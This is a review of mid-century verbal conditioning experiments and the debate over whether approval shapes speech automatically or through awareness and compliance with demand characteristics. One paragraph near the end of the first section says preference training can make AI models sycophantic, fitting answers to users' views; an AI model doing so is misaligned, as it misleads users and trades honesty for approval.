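# Demand characteristics and compliance as an explanation of approval-shaped speech in experiments

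## Verbal conditioning experiments and the idea of demand characteristics

Verbal conditioning means getting people to say a certain kind of thing more often by following it with a sign of approval, such as a murmured "mmm-hmm" or the word "good". It became a busy field of American psychology in the 1950s, when several researchers reported that these small signs could change what people said without the speakers noticing. Critics replied that the subjects had worked out what the experimenter wanted and gone along with it, so that the "conditioning" was ordinary social compliance. The cues from which subjects infer what an experimenter wants are called demand characteristics, a term the psychiatrist Martin Orne introduced in 1959.

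The method came from work with animals. B. F. Skinner had studied how a rat presses a lever more often when a press brings food. He used the term operant conditioning for this process, in which behaviour becomes more frequent because of what follows it. The event that follows is a reinforcer if it has that effect. Kennedy (1967), in *A comparison of the reinforcing value of five stimuli conditions*, quotes Skinner's rule that "the only defining characteristic of a reinforcing stimulus is that it reinforces". Food is a reinforcer for a hungry rat but may not be one for a rat that has just eaten. An experimenter has to count responses to find out whether "good" is a reinforcer for a student or a hospital patient.

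Skinner thought that speech followed the same principles as lever-pressing. Edward Thorndike had already tried verbal rewards and punishments on speech in the 1930s, but according to Kennedy, for the next twenty years psychologists mostly studied talk for the feelings, ideas and attitudes it expressed. The new experiments studied the words themselves as behaviour. Counsellors and psychotherapists took an interest because "mm-hmm" is a large part of what they say to clients, and a therapist who believes he is only listening might be influencing what the client says. About thirty-five such studies had appeared in the 1950s when reviewers first surveyed them, and by 1967 there were several hundred.

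### Greenspoon's word-naming session

Many verbal conditioning experiments followed the pattern of Joel Greenspoon's, published in 1955. Maxwell (1970) gives the fullest later account in *The Effects of Degree of Structure of Paradigm and Reinforcement on Awareness*, which cites the original by page. Greenspoon recruited seventy-five college students from elementary psychology and speech classes. Each spent fifty minutes in the experiment, and their only task was to say words. Thaver (1966), in *Relationship of Generalization to Awareness in Verbal Conditioning*, adds that they had to say single words, not phrases or sentences. Greenspoon did not tell the students that some words would matter more than others.

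*The Role of Awareness in Verbal Learning* (Bulgarella, 1965) describes an experiment in which students said words while an experimenter responded to some of them. There were four experimental groups. The response was either "mmm-hmm" or "huh-uh", and it followed either plural nouns or every word that was not a plural noun. In one group, for example, a student who said "table, running, green, dogs" would hear "mmm-hmm" only after "dogs". Later in the session the experimenter stopped murmuring to see whether plural nouns would become less frequent again; psychologists call this phase extinction. A control group said words for the same length of time and heard neither sound. The argument depends on the comparison with this group, because people who name words for most of an hour may well start to say more or fewer plurals without any encouragement.

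Students who heard "mmm-hmm" after plural nouns said more of them than the controls did, and more than twice as many according to *Verbal Conditioning*, a reference entry (Ungvarsky, 2023). "Huh-uh" after plural nouns made them rarer, according to both Maxwell and Bulgarella, though Thaver reports that it had no effect. When the sounds followed all other words instead, both made those words more frequent, even though most English speakers would take "huh-uh" for a mild no. Greenspoon concluded that whether a sound reinforces depends partly on the kind of response it follows. Since most words are not plural nouns, students in those groups also heard a murmur after most of what they said, which may simply have kept them talking.

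At the end of the experiment, Greenspoon asked each student four questions to find out whether they had connected the sound with the kind of word. He dropped the data from the ten who had, which left sixty-five students in the analysis. Dixon (1966), in *The Effect of Response Class and Inter-Trial Activity on Verbal Operant Conditioning*, traces this practice to Skinner's view that "a reinforcing connection need not be obvious to the individual reinforced". If reinforcement works without being understood, researchers can test it most clearly on people who have not understood it.

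That step made the finding striking, but it was also the weak point, because the claim that speech had changed without awareness depended on four questions asked afterwards. A student who had partly worked out the rule, or had worked it out fully but didn't say so, stayed in the analysis as "unaware".

A repetition of the experiment at Harvard shows how much subjects could report when someone asked them an open question. In *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, a paper accepted for publication in 1955, fifteen psychology students tested seventeen fellow students, nearly always in the subject's own rooms. Each subject said 800 words. The experimenter gave no sign during the first hundred, to establish a starting rate, and then reinforced either plural nouns or adverbs for the next three hundred. Half the experimenters said "mmm-hmm" or "good"; the other half made a visible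 show of writing the word down. Plural nouns became more frequent in 13 of 14 subjects, with a median increase of 95 per cent, and the writing worked about as well as the murmur. (Adverbs were a poor choice, because nine subjects had not said a single one before reinforcement began.)

Twelve of the fourteen subjects mentioned the murmurs or the note-taking when they could say anything about the experiment. Six correctly named the reinforced class of words, and four gave no sign of knowing it. In a second experiment, the same experimenters reinforced travel words or words for living things. Some subjects described a deliberate choice rather than an automatic response: "I knew you liked cities, states, and countries, and so I said them". But a few people whose speech had changed could report neither the sign of approval nor the kind of word they had been saying more often, and the paper found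 no striking difference in behaviour between them and the rest. Both sides of the later argument could find support in these thirty-odd conversations.

### Taffel's cards

Charles Taffel's procedure, also published in 1955, narrowed the subject's choice of words. Each white three-by-five-inch index card had a past-tense verb in the middle and the pronouns "I", "you", "we", "he", "she" and "they". The subject made up a sentence that began with one of the pronouns and used the verb. Given "walked", someone might say "He walked to the station." The experimenter stayed silent for the first twenty cards to measure how often the subject chose each pronoun without reinforcement. From the twenty-first card on, the experimenter said "good" after every sentence that began with "I" or "we".

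Taffel studied ninety hospital patients, some psychotic and some neurotic, to learn how verbal conditioning might serve in psychotherapy and whether anxious people were more open to it. Each patient went through eighty cards. According to Maxwell, one group heard "good" after sentences with "I" or "we", a second saw a lightbulb flash after the same sentences, and a third got no response. "Good" increased the use of these pronouns, but the flash did not. The amount of conditioning also varied with the patients' scores on an anxiety questionnaire. After a short interview, Taffel judged that none of the patients knew the experiment's purpose or what "good" had followed.

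Other researchers published results from Taffel's task before his own article appeared. Bulgarella describes a 1954 experiment by Cohen, Kalish, Thurston and Cohen that used the same eighty cards and two pronouns, in which the experimenter said "good" in an unemotional voice. This was presumably meant to keep everything constant except the word, but a listener might well wonder why a stranger said "good" after some sentences and not others.

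That puzzle is easier in Taffel's procedure than in Greenspoon's. Greenspoon's students could say any word they knew, and few people think of their own speech as divided into plural nouns and everything else. Taffel's patients chose repeatedly from the same six pronouns and had time to think between cards. Someone who picked pronouns at random would start with "I" or "we" on one card in three, and so would soon see many examples of which pronouns earned "good" and which did not. Maxwell therefore expected the cards to produce more subjects who could state the rule.

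### What subjects might be aware of

"Awareness" in the early papers usually meant contingency awareness, which is knowing which events go together in the study. In the card task, this is knowing that "good" follows sentences beginning with "I" or "we". Demand awareness is knowing how the experimenter expects one to respond, which in the card task is with more of those sentences as the cards go by. Monte Page distinguished the two in *Social Psychology of a Classical Conditioning of Attitudes Experiment* (1969), a study of a different procedure in which subjects saw nonsense syllables while hearing pleasant or unpleasant words, and then rated the syllables. Some subjects noticed which syllables went with the pleasant words. Some also realised that the experimenter expected them to rate those syllables as pleasant. Page thought this realisation mattered because only then did a subject have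 to decide whether to go along.

In the card task, too, a patient could notice that "good" comes after "I" and take it as a comment on grammar, or as politeness, without supposing that the experimenter wanted more sentences with "I". Even a patient who understood what the experimenter wanted might ignore it. In *Data Desirability, Experimenter Expectancy, and the Results of Psychological Research*, Rosenthal, Kohn and colleagues (1966) ran a version of the task with sixty women from a Boston secretarial school, who wrote each sentence down and then read it aloud. After twenty cards without comment and sixty with "good", they counted 17 per cent of the women as clearly aware of the rule, 8 per cent as vaguely aware and 75 per cent as clearly unaware. A few of the clearly aware women mentioned deciding to go along with the experimenter or deciding not to.

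Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, defined demand characteristics as all the cues that convey an experimental hypothesis to the subject. In the card task these would include the word "good", the experimenter's silence during the twenty cards before it, anything the subject had already heard about psychologists, and how the experimenter otherwise behaved.

Rosenthal and colleagues found mixed evidence that experimenters' expectations and wishes affect verbal conditioning. Their nineteen experimenters were graduate students in engineering and applied physics, who all said "good" after the same two pronouns, "I" and "we." Instructions left on each experimenter's desk predicted that his subjects would condition either well or poorly. They also described people who condition well as either quick learners or easily manipulated. Since the experimenters believed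 their subjects resembled them in personality, the first description made a strong result flattering and the second made it embarrassing. Experimenters who both expected and wanted conditioning got an average rise of 3.0 "I" and "we" sentences between the first twenty cards and the last twenty. Those who expected it without wanting it got 0.8, and those who wanted it without expecting it got 1.3.

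So something about the experimenter besides the word "good" was affecting the result. But the men who neither expected nor wanted conditioning got a rise of 3.1, as large as any, which is hard to explain if subjects were simply picking up the experimenter's hopes. The women rated the men whose wishes and expectations agreed as more casual and more courteous, and perhaps subjects respond more easily to an experimenter who is at ease. Each condition had only four or five experimenters, so the results support only tentative conclusions.

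### Four explanations

Psychologists have offered four main accounts of why approval changes what people say in these experiments. According to the oldest, approval automatically strengthens the kind of utterance it follows, as food strengthens lever-pressing, whether or not the speaker notices. Don Dulany, Charles Spielberger and others held that the speaker learns a rule, such as "sentences with 'I' earn 'good'", and follows it willingly. A third account is that the speaker works out the purpose of the experiment and cooperates with it. *Cooperation with demand characteristics and the bimodal distribution of verbal conditioning data* (Page and Lumia, 1968) applied this account to a pronoun task. The fourth is that "mmm-hmm" and "good" give the speaker information about the listener, as they do in any conversation, and the speaker adjusts to what the listener seems to follow, like or want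 to hear more about.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same subject. Someone who learns the rule may follow it to help the experimenter, and subjects have to learn from "good" what the experimenter wants before they can comply. The explanations differ most clearly in what they predict for individual subjects. If someone has noticed nothing and still says more plural nouns, a learned rule cannot be the reason. Automatic strengthening, in turn, has difficulty accounting for a subject who knows the rule but says no more plural nouns than before.

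The same question has come up about AI assistants, whose speech is also shaped by approval. In preference-based training, human or automated raters compare a language model's answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more of the kind the raters prefer. A common fault in the resulting assistants is sycophancy, which in AI research usually means fitting answers to the user's views. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training could strengthen agreeable phrases much as "good" was supposed to strengthen "I" and "we", or it could produce a model that infers what a particular user expects and answers accordingly.

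## The view that approval strengthens speech automatically

Reinforcement theorists identify verbal conditioning by counting how often a speaker gives the approved response. If someone says more plural nouns while the experimenter approves of them and fewer when the approval stops, these theorists conclude that conditioning has taken place, whatever the speaker says about it afterwards.

William Verplanck (1962) defended this position in *Verbal concept "Mediators" as simple operants*. He complained that critics who explained conditioning by awareness had said very little about how awareness changes behaviour. He proposed that a subject's account of the rule is itself behaviour. When someone in the card task says "you like sentences with 'I'", the experimenter's approval may have strengthened that remark along with the sentences. The remark and the sentences could then become more frequent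 together without either causing the other.

Verplanck also argued that a sudden improvement is poor evidence that a person has put a rule into words, because rats improve suddenly too. Once a rat has pressed the lever and received food, it usually presses again as quickly as it will after a hundred rewards.

Verplanck and Stuart Oskamp tried to separate rules from behaviour experimentally. They gave college students 110 children's trading cards to sort into two piles. Half the cards showed a single object or figure and belonged on the right, and the other half showed two or more and belonged on the left. Some students had to state the rule they were following before they placed each card. The experimenter said "right" or "wrong" to some of these students according to where they put the card, and to others according only to the rule they stated. Once a student had given ten correct responses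 in a row, the experimenter began to call four in every ten correct responses "wrong".

Over the last fifty trials, students whose rules earned approval stated a correct rule on 94 per cent of trials but put the card in the correct pile on only 77 per cent. Students whose placements earned approval stated a correct rule on 48 per cent of trials and placed the card correctly on 72 per cent. Verplanck concluded that people's rules do not always match the behaviour the rules are supposed to direct.

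The results for students rewarded for placements are weaker evidence than they look. With two piles, a guess is right half the time, so a student who followed the correct rule on 48 per cent of trials and guessed on the rest would place about 74 per cent of the cards correctly, slightly more than these students did. The other group's results are harder to dismiss, because on at least one trial in six they announced the correct rule but put the card in the wrong pile. However, they had been hearing "wrong" after many correct answers, so they might well have tried the other pile to see what would happen.

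### Opinions in ordinary conversation

Verplanck's best-known experiment, reported in *The Control Of The Content Of Conversation* (1955), avoided the question of rules by using people who did not know they were in an experiment. Seventeen students held half-hour conversations with twenty-four people, mostly friends and roommates but also an uncle and a date. They talked about whatever came up, including Marxism, vacations, the theory of music and Liberace. The students kept count with marks that looked like doodles or with marks in the margin of a book.

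An opinion was any statement that began with a phrase such as "I think", "I believe" or "It seems to me". For the first ten minutes the student only counted opinions. For the next ten the student either agreed with every opinion, by saying "You're right" or nodding, or paraphrased it. In the last ten minutes the student either disagreed with every opinion or stopped responding. With seven of the twenty-four people, agreement came first, then silence, then agreement again. This showed whether opinions simply become more common as a conversation goes on.

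In the main groups, the median share of statements that were opinions was 32 per cent at the start, 56 per cent while the student was agreeing or paraphrasing, and 33 per cent afterwards. In the comparison group the median went from 57 per cent down to 30 and back up to 60. All twenty-four people gave a higher proportion of opinions when the student agreed with or paraphrased them, and twenty-one gave a lower proportion when the student stopped. The total number of statements per minute hardly changed, so people were saying different things and not just talking more.

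Nobody seemed to notice anything odd, although some became angry when their friend kept disagreeing. Verplanck described the experiment to an acquaintance, who then tried it on him, and Verplanck showed the effect without noticing.

If the results are sound, they are a serious problem for the view that subjects cooperate with the experimenter's purpose, since a roommate who thinks he is chatting has no hypothesis to confirm. (Another explanation is that he may talk differently to a friend who seems interested.) But only one of the seventeen students used a tape recorder. The others decided during the conversation what counted as an opinion, and they knew what they were supposed to find. Verplanck considered whether the students had made up the data and rejected the idea "without hesitation", citing their earlier work and the internal consistency of the results.

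In 1961, Nathan Azrin and colleagues reported that they had repeated Verplanck's study with their own student experimenters. At first the students' results looked like his. When the researchers questioned the students more closely about how they got those results, they found that some had invented data and others had not followed the procedure.

This doesn't prove that Verplanck's students did the same, but it removes most of his reason for confidence, because invented data tend to be consistent too. Every student who carried out the conversation experiment got the expected rise with every person they talked to. That is also surprising, because Verplanck (1956), in *The Operant Conditioning of Human Motor Behavior*, reported that about a third of his students failed with their first subject at a much simpler task, in which the subject had agreed to take part and was trying to earn points.

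So demand characteristics may have affected the experimenters instead of their friends. The experimenters were students who knew what their teacher expected. The problem continued after the 1960s. In *Sixty years after Orne's American Psychologist article*, Corneille and Lush describe a 2012 experiment by Doyen and colleagues on whether cues about old age make people walk more slowly without realising it. Participants walked slower or faster depending on which result the experimenter expected.

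### Approval from people with prestige

One year Verplanck's introductory laboratory class tried to reproduce Greenspoon's result with plural nouns. A few students succeeded with some subjects, but most failed with every subject they tried. *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants*, by contrast, called the effect easy to reproduce. To Verplanck, the successful students seemed to be the best-looking, most mature and most socially acceptable, and they "tended to have prestige". He inferred that the procedure works when the subject cares what the experimenter does.

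This was a casual impression, and nobody measured prestige. If it is right, a murmur of approval is less like food than the theory suggests, because a hungry rat will press a lever for food no matter who fills the dispenser. Reinforcement theorists can reply that "mmm-hmm" from an admired person is a stronger reinforcer. But they define a reinforcer by its effect, so if the rate of the approved speech doesn't rise, the murmur was not a reinforcer for that subject, and no failure can count against the theory. People also try harder to please someone they admire, so a compliance theorist would have predicted the same pattern.

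Verplanck's solution was to make subjects pay attention. The experimenter told them, "Your job is to work for points", and tapped a pencil on the table whenever they did the chosen thing, such as touching their chin. Subjects wrote down each point as they earned it. Failures became much less common. Some subjects who were responding at a high and steady rate could not say what was earning them points, which gives the automatic view some support. But Verplanck got reliable results by openly asking subjects to cooperate, so the method can't show that approval works on people who aren't trying to earn it.

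Verplanck noticed that a person who knew a little about conditioning might try to work out how he was "supposed to behave" and to "give good data". Such people wanted to help but didn't yet know how, and they did so many different things that the experimenter had trouble picking out the response to reinforce.

### People who could not state the rule

Thaver tested the automatic view on University of Hawaii students, using a task with hostile and neutral verbs in which the experimenter approved of one kind or the other. Students who could state the rule in later interviews changed more than those who couldn't, but both groups changed clearly. Some students named colours between trials, which presumably left them less time to think about the experiment. Naming colours made no difference to the conditioning or to how many students became aware.

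*Awareness in Verbal Conditioning* reports the opposite result, that only aware subjects increased their use of the approved pronouns. The experiment used Taffel's card task but replaced the interview with a new, objective test of awareness. Different groups also went through different numbers of trials with approval, and the longer sessions did not produce more of the approved sentences. That second result does not fit easily with a theory in which each "good" adds a little strength, unless people reach their full rate almost at once, as Verplanck's rats did.

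The two experiments may disagree because they sorted people differently. A brief interview can miss people who know the rule, and the questions in a long one can reveal the rule. Thaver thought that with enough questions, even subjects who had shown no conditioning would eventually state the rule, especially in a simple task.

Another way to test the automatic view is to see whether the change lasts after the experimenter has left. In a 1965 study that Thaver describes, Chester Insko had interviewers telephone people and approve of favourable remarks about a Hawaiian festival. Those people remained more favourable when they later filled in a questionnaire in class that covered the festival among several other subjects. During counselling sessions, John Krumboltz and a colleague approved when students talked about finding information on colleges and jobs. Afterwards these students looked for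 such information more, for instance by writing to colleges.

It is hard to see whom these people were trying to please. However, other researchers found no such carry-over. Joel Greenspoon himself and a colleague named Ward found none when the experimenter and the room changed. This result would be expected if subjects were obliging one particular experimenter, but it also fits automatic strengthening, because animals often respond only in the surroundings where they got the food.

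### The double-agent experiments

In a 1969 experiment, Howard Rosenfeld and Donald Baer misled the subject about who was conditioning whom. The subject interviewed another person and believed that he was the experimenter, whose job was to make the interviewee perform a particular movement more often by reinforcing it. The interviewee was actually the experimenter.

The interviewer had two short verbal prompts, and the interviewee made the movement after only one of them. The interviewer was trying to condition the interviewee, so he saw each movement as a small success. If these successes strengthened whatever he had just said, he should use that prompt more often, then shift toward the other prompt when the interviewee began to reward that one instead.

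It shifted seven times. Slow drift or a growing fondness for one phrase can't explain a preference that keeps changing direction when the reward does. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, all seven would have gone the right way by chance once in 128 attempts. (The odds are less impressive if the interviewee waited for each shift before switching.)

Rosenfeld and Baer often asked the interviewer during the experiment what he had noticed, so they did not have to depend on his memory at the end. He was unaware that his speech was changing. He had theories about why he was more successful at some times than at others, but none of them involved which prompt he had used.

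This is the hardest result for a demand account to explain. The interviewer certainly felt some pressure to do well, but he thought the experiment was about the other person's movements, which gave him no reason to choose one prompt over the other. To cooperate with the real hypothesis, he would have had to suspect that he was the subject. Ordinary politeness doesn't easily explain the result either, because the movement was not a sign of approval and he did not take it for one.

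The same feature limits what the experiment shows about approval. The interviewer was working hard to produce the movement, so his reward was success at a task he cared about. A student who hears "mmm-hmm" while naming words may not want anything from the experimenter. Rosenfeld and Baer thought that a person may unknowingly let someone else control his speech because he is trying to control that person. Their claim is more specific than the view that approval strengthens whatever speech it follows.

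The small number of people is a more obvious weakness. The seven reversals came from one interviewer, and the procedure did not work equally well with others. Rosenfeld and Baer suggested that the setting might matter, or how people already used the two prompts. That is reasonable, but it doesn't establish how common the effect is. One good case is enough to show that conditioning without awareness can happen, but not that it usually happened to Greenspoon's students.

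The interviewer may also have held a theory that was wrong but useful. If he thought the interviewee responded to encouragement, and one prompt sounded more encouraging, he would use it more often and have some success. If asked, he would then talk about encouragement, not the prompt. Subjects do hold such half-right ideas. In *Some observations*, ten people noticed the murmur but could not name the kind of word it followed, and five of them named something close. One answered "geographic locations" when the experimenter was approving of travel words. To explain the double-agent result, though, the interviewer would have had to change such a theory seven times, in step with the reward, without realizing that the prompts themselves mattered. This is possible but seems unlikely.

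The interviewee knew the purpose of the experiment and had to decide in the moment when to move, so he could have given other cues or misjudged what he heard. In 1970 Rosenfeld and Baer published a version, the double-agent robot procedure, that replaced him with an automated partner. Unlike Azrin's students, an automated partner could not lean forward eagerly when the right prompt came or count a doubtful case in favour of the theory.

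### Later tests of learning without awareness

Since then, researchers have studied learning without awareness with larger samples and stricter checks, though mostly in tasks that do not involve speech. Much of this work is on evaluative conditioning, in which people come to like or dislike something because they have seen it paired with pleasant or unpleasant things.

Michael Olson and Russell Fazio introduced the "surveillance task" in 2001. Participants watched a stream of words and pictures and responded whenever a particular target appeared. One cartoon character repeatedly appeared with pleasant words and pictures, and another with unpleasant ones. Participants later preferred the first character, even those who seemed not to have noticed the pairings.

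In 2021, Tal Moran and colleagues published a repeat of the experiment with 1,478 people. They found a small effect when they excluded aware participants by Olson and Fazio's original standard, but no effect when they used three other standards of awareness. The study therefore replicated the original result, but the claim that the effect happens without awareness depends on how one decides who was aware.

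Questioning participants after an experiment is an unreliable way to find out whether they knew the rule. Corneille and Lush point out that it works only if people can observe their own thinking accurately, put it into words, and are willing to tell the experimenter. They cite an experiment by Nichols and Maner (2008) in which participants were told the hypothesis at the start, yet none admitted to knowing it afterwards. If some people who know the rule are placed in the "unaware" group, that group will show an effect even if approval does not strengthen speech automatically. This could explain both Thaver's result and the result of the surveillance task.

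Subliminal experiments avoid the problem by showing things too briefly for people to recognise them. Christoph Stahl, Julia Haaf and Olivier Corneille ran a series of these in 2016 and found no evaluative conditioning for pictures that people could not identify. The effect was sometimes absent even when people could identify a picture somewhat better than chance.

Instrumental (operant) conditioning is closer to Greenspoon's experiment. In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people could learn which hidden symbols were worth betting on. Each symbol appeared for a fraction of a second between other images, and participants then chose whether to risk money. They won more than they lost, although they could not tell the symbols apart. Lina Skora and colleagues tested the same kind of learning in 2021 and found that people learned only when they were conscious of the symbols.

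These failures are evidence against a general ability to learn from unseen events, but Greenspoon's students could hear the murmur. They supposedly missed its connection with plural nouns. The surveillance task is closer to Greenspoon's experiment because everything in it is visible, but its participants only watch, and nothing they say has any consequence. In the double-agent interview, the interviewer could see every movement, and the movements depended on what he had said. A version of that interview with many more interviewers, and with questions good enough to detect partly correct theories, would be a better test of automatic strengthening than any of the subliminal experiments.

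## The view that subjects learn the rule and decide to follow it

Don Dulany, Charles Spielberger and Douglas DeNike saw the word "good" as information. A student in the card task could use it to guess the rule and then decide whether to follow it. According to *Verbal Conditioning Awareness and Intelligence*, the psychologist Farber expected in 1963 that "symbolic mediational processes", roughly the things people say to themselves between hearing "good" and speaking again, would be a large part of the explanation. He thought differences in intelligence might therefore explain some of the differences in conditioning.

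If these psychologists are right, people's speech should change at about the time they find a useful rule, not before. The double-agent interviewer is hard to explain on this view, because his speech kept shifting although he never suspected why, but he was one person in an unusual situation.

The early interviews may have missed people who were aware. In 1961 Levin, a student of Spielberger's, ran the card task and then asked both a few general questions, like those in the early interviews, and a longer series of specific ones. Bulgarella reports that the short interview identified three of the sixty people as aware and the longer one identified another sixteen. When Levin excluded only the three, the rest seemed to have learned without awareness, but when he excluded all nineteen, the others showed no learning as a group.

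Some of Levin's subjects had noticed that "good" followed one of the two pronouns but not that it followed the other, and they used only the pronoun they had noticed more often. Automatic strengthening should have raised both. (It is possible, though, that these people noticed "I" because they were already saying it more.)

### Wrong rules that work

Dulany repeated Greenspoon's experiment in 1961. None of his subjects could say that "mmm-hmm" followed plural nouns, so by Greenspoon's standard all of them were unaware. But Dixon reports that 34 of them thought the experimenter was studying their associations, and that 11 of those 34 believed he approved when they stayed in the same category.

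A subject can be wrong about the rule and still earn approval by following his own theory. Suppose the experimenter says "mmm-hmm" after every plural noun. A subject says "diamonds", hears the murmur and decides that the experimenter likes jewels. He goes on to "rubies" and "pearls", which earn the same murmur because people usually list kinds of things in the plural. If he switches to "running" or "green", the murmur stops, which seems to confirm his theory. At the end he tells the interviewer that he was supposed to stay on one subject. Because he doesn't mention plural nouns, the interviewer records him as unaware, although he knew what he was doing and why.

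Dulany called such a belief a correlated hypothesis. The eleven who held it produced clearly more plural nouns than the control group. Those who thought only that the study was about associations showed a moderate increase, and those with no hypothesis did no better than the controls.

Greenspoon replied in 1963 that these people might only have been describing what they had done. One plural noun tends to bring another to mind, so approval could have strengthened runs of plurals even if the speaker had no theory. When asked later, the speaker would look back, see a list of jewels and report that he had been staying in a category.

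In 1963 DeNike and Spielberger sorted subjects into those with the correct hypothesis, those with another hypothesis that could have helped, and those with neither. Only those with the correct hypothesis improved significantly, so correlated hypotheses may explain less of Greenspoon's result than Dulany supposed. In both experiments, however, subjects with no useful hypothesis didn't improve.

### When people become aware

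One way to answer Greenspoon is to ask people for their thoughts while they are still saying words, as DeNike did in 1964. He stopped his subjects after every 25 words and had them write down what they were thinking about the experiment. Later he used the notes to find the 25-word block in which each person first showed awareness of the rule. People began to say more of the approved words in that same block.

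This is better evidence than any interview at the end, because if the strengthening were automatic, the change would have no reason to wait for the insight. Some doubt remains, since twenty-five words is long enough for a person to have changed first and noticed afterwards. DeNike also repeatedly asked people to think about the experiment, which probably led some of them to look for a rule they would otherwise have missed.

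Two older experiments that Bulgarella describes gave more mixed results. In 1952 Postman and Jarrett said "right" when a subject answered a word with one that might follow it in a phrase, and asked for the rule after every twenty words. Subjects who eventually stated the rule had been improving gradually before they could state it, while those who never stated it didn't learn a significant amount. In 1955 Philbrick and Postman had subjects answer each word with a number. The correct number was one less than the number of letters in the word. Even subjects who never found the rule improved, though they did worse than those who found it.

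Dulany's idea helps with both. Someone who has worked out only that longer words need bigger numbers will get more answers right without being able to state the rule, and it would be odd to say they knew nothing. But the same idea makes the cognitive view hard to test, because almost anyone who improves will have had some thought that fits the task a little, and a patient interviewer can usually find it.

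### Dulany's formula

People can know a rule without following it, so Dulany also needed to explain how they decide whether to follow it. He published one version of his explanation in 1962 and a fuller one in 1968. McPhee (1975), in *A Reconceptualized Model of Message-Attitude-Behavior Relationships*, sets out the later version, which has six quantities, each standing for a statement that the subject can accept or reject.

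| Symbol | Name | What the subject believes in the card task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RHd | Hypothesis of the distribution of reinforcement | "Good" follows sentences with "I" or "we" |
| RHs | Hypothesis of the significance of a reinforcer | "Good" means I have just done what I am supposed to do |
| BH | Behavioural hypothesis | I am supposed to make sentences with "I" or "we" |
| RSv | Subjective value of a reinforcer | Hearing "good" is pleasant |
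| MC | Motivation to comply | I want to do whatever I am supposed to do |
| BI | Behavioural intention | I am trying to make sentences with "I" or "we" |

Two equations connect them:

BH = w0 (RHd × RHs)

BI = w1 (RHd × RSv) + w2 (BH × MC)

Researchers estimate the weights, w, from the data. According to the first equation, people conclude that they are supposed to say "I" if they think that "good" follows "I" and that "good" means they have done the right thing. The second equation includes two reasons for acting on what they know. One is the reward, which is the expectation of hearing "good" multiplied by how pleasant it is to hear. The other is compliance, which is what people think they are supposed to do multiplied by how much they want to do it. Dulany held that BI determines behaviour for conscious acts that a person is able to perform.

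As an example, take two students, Ruth and Frank, and let every weight be 1. Each quantity runs from −1 to +1, where zero means indifference or no opinion. Both students are sure that "good" follows "I" and "we" (RHd = 1) and that it means they are doing what they should (RHs = 1), so BH is 1 for both. Both find the word very mildly pleasant (RSv = 0.2). Ruth wants to do what the experimenter wants, so her MC is 1:

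BI = (1 × 0.2) + (1 × 1) = 1.2

Frank slightly resents being steered, and his MC is −0.2:

BI = (1 × 0.2) + (1 × −0.2) = 0

Ruth will start most of her sentences with "I" or "we". Frank knows what she knows, but he tries neither to use the two pronouns nor to avoid them, so his record will look like that of someone who has noticed nothing. If he resented it more, he would start avoiding them.

A third student thinks "good" is only politeness, so his RHs is zero. His BH is then zero too, so it doesn't matter how cooperative he is. His only reason to say "I" more often is the slight pleasure of hearing "good".

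The multiplication matters because that reason disappears if either factor is zero. A very obliging person gains nothing from being obliging if they have no idea what the experimenter wants.

Dulany's 1962 results fit the idea that intention is the last step before performance. According to Dixon, performance correlated 0.71 with intention, 0.57 with what subjects thought they were supposed to do, and 0.36 with their hypothesis about reinforcement. Intention therefore accounted for about half the variation in performance between people, and the reinforcement hypothesis for only about an eighth. McPhee reports that in the 1968 experiment the components together accounted for 77 per cent of the variation in intention.

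That is a very high figure for psychology, but it describes how well a person's answers to some questions predict her answer to another. People like to sound consistent, so someone who has just agreed that she is supposed to say "I", and that she wants to do what she is supposed to, is unlikely to say that she is trying to do something else.

The formula also did worse when other researchers tested it. Dixon and William Oakes (1965) had some subjects name colours between trials. These subjects changed as much as the others, but none of Dulany's measures predicted how much any of them changed. Among the subjects who did not name colours, the hypothesis about reinforcement was related to conditioning, but the pattern Dulany had reported among the measures did not appear.

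The social psychologist Martin Fishbein turned Dulany's model into a general theory of how attitudes lead to behaviour, and it has lasted longer in that field than in conditioning research. McPhee's own adaptation, which he used to predict whether communication students would intend to go to a public lecture, accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in their intentions. Intentions may be easier to predict in the laboratory, because a subject there has few reasons to prefer one pronoun to another apart from what the experimenter seems to want.

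### People who know but do not want to

The most direct test is to give people the same knowledge and change only their willingness. In 1963 Paul Ekman, Leonard Krasner and Leonard Ullmann gave aware subjects either a favourable or an unfavourable attitude to the task. In the title of their paper, *The interaction of set and awareness as determinants of response to verbal conditioning*, "set" means the attitude a subject brings to the task. Dulany's formula predicts an interaction because it multiplies MC by BH, so knowledge should help willing subjects and do little for unwilling ones.

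Dixon describes a contrary finding from a 1963 study by Moss, who used instructions to put people in a positive, neutral or negative frame of mind about awareness. The instructions changed how aware people seemed to be but did not affect their conditioning.

Other researchers measured willingness instead of trying to change it. Spielberger, Levin and Shepard (1962) asked people in the card task how much they had wanted the experimenter to say "good". Among those who knew the rule, people who wanted it very much learned more than those who wanted it somewhat or didn't care. Spielberger, Berger and Howard found the same relationship a year later. This supports the view, though people who had worked to earn "good" might well have said afterwards that they wanted it.

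In an experiment by Paul, Eriksen and Humphreys (1962), subjects sat in a chamber at 105 degrees Fahrenheit, working on a task that was only a pretext. Whenever a subject made a certain movement, of the face or mouth for instance, they got a puff of cool air. Nearly everyone wanted the cool air very much, but only the people who had noticed the connection made the movement more often. Cool air in a hot room is much closer to food for a hungry rat than a murmur is, so if rewards strengthened behaviour automatically, the people who hadn't noticed the connection should have made the movement more often too.

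### Telling subjects the rule in advance

If subjects only need to know the rule and be willing to follow it, an experimenter could skip most of the conditioning and tell them the rule. Richman, Riddle and colleagues (1970), in *The relationship between awareness and verbal conditioning*, tried this with eighty students at the University of Cincinnati. Each student arrived to find someone sitting outside the room who appeared to be another subject but was one of the researchers. This person only made small talk with half the students. The researcher also told the other half that the experimenter seemed to want sentences with "I" or "we", that he was probably worried about getting the right results for his doctorate, and that they had "better not say I told you about it."

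The students then made up a hundred sentences in the card task. The experimenter was silent for the first twenty, said "good" after "I" and "we" sentences for the next fifty, and was silent again for the last thirty.

During the first twenty cards, the informed students used "I" and "we" much more than the others, by about one and a half sentences in every ten. The experimenter hadn't yet said "good" to anybody, so the difference came from the students doing what they had heard he wanted, not from reinforcement.

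Once the experimenter began to say "good", the informed students' advantage mostly disappeared. Both groups used more "I" and "we" sentences as the cards went by, and they did not differ reliably in how many they used or how fast the number rose. Before making this comparison, Richman and colleagues raised the uninformed students' scores to allow for the informed group's head start. The correction is odd because the head start was the effect they were studying, but the uncorrected scores didn't differ reliably either.

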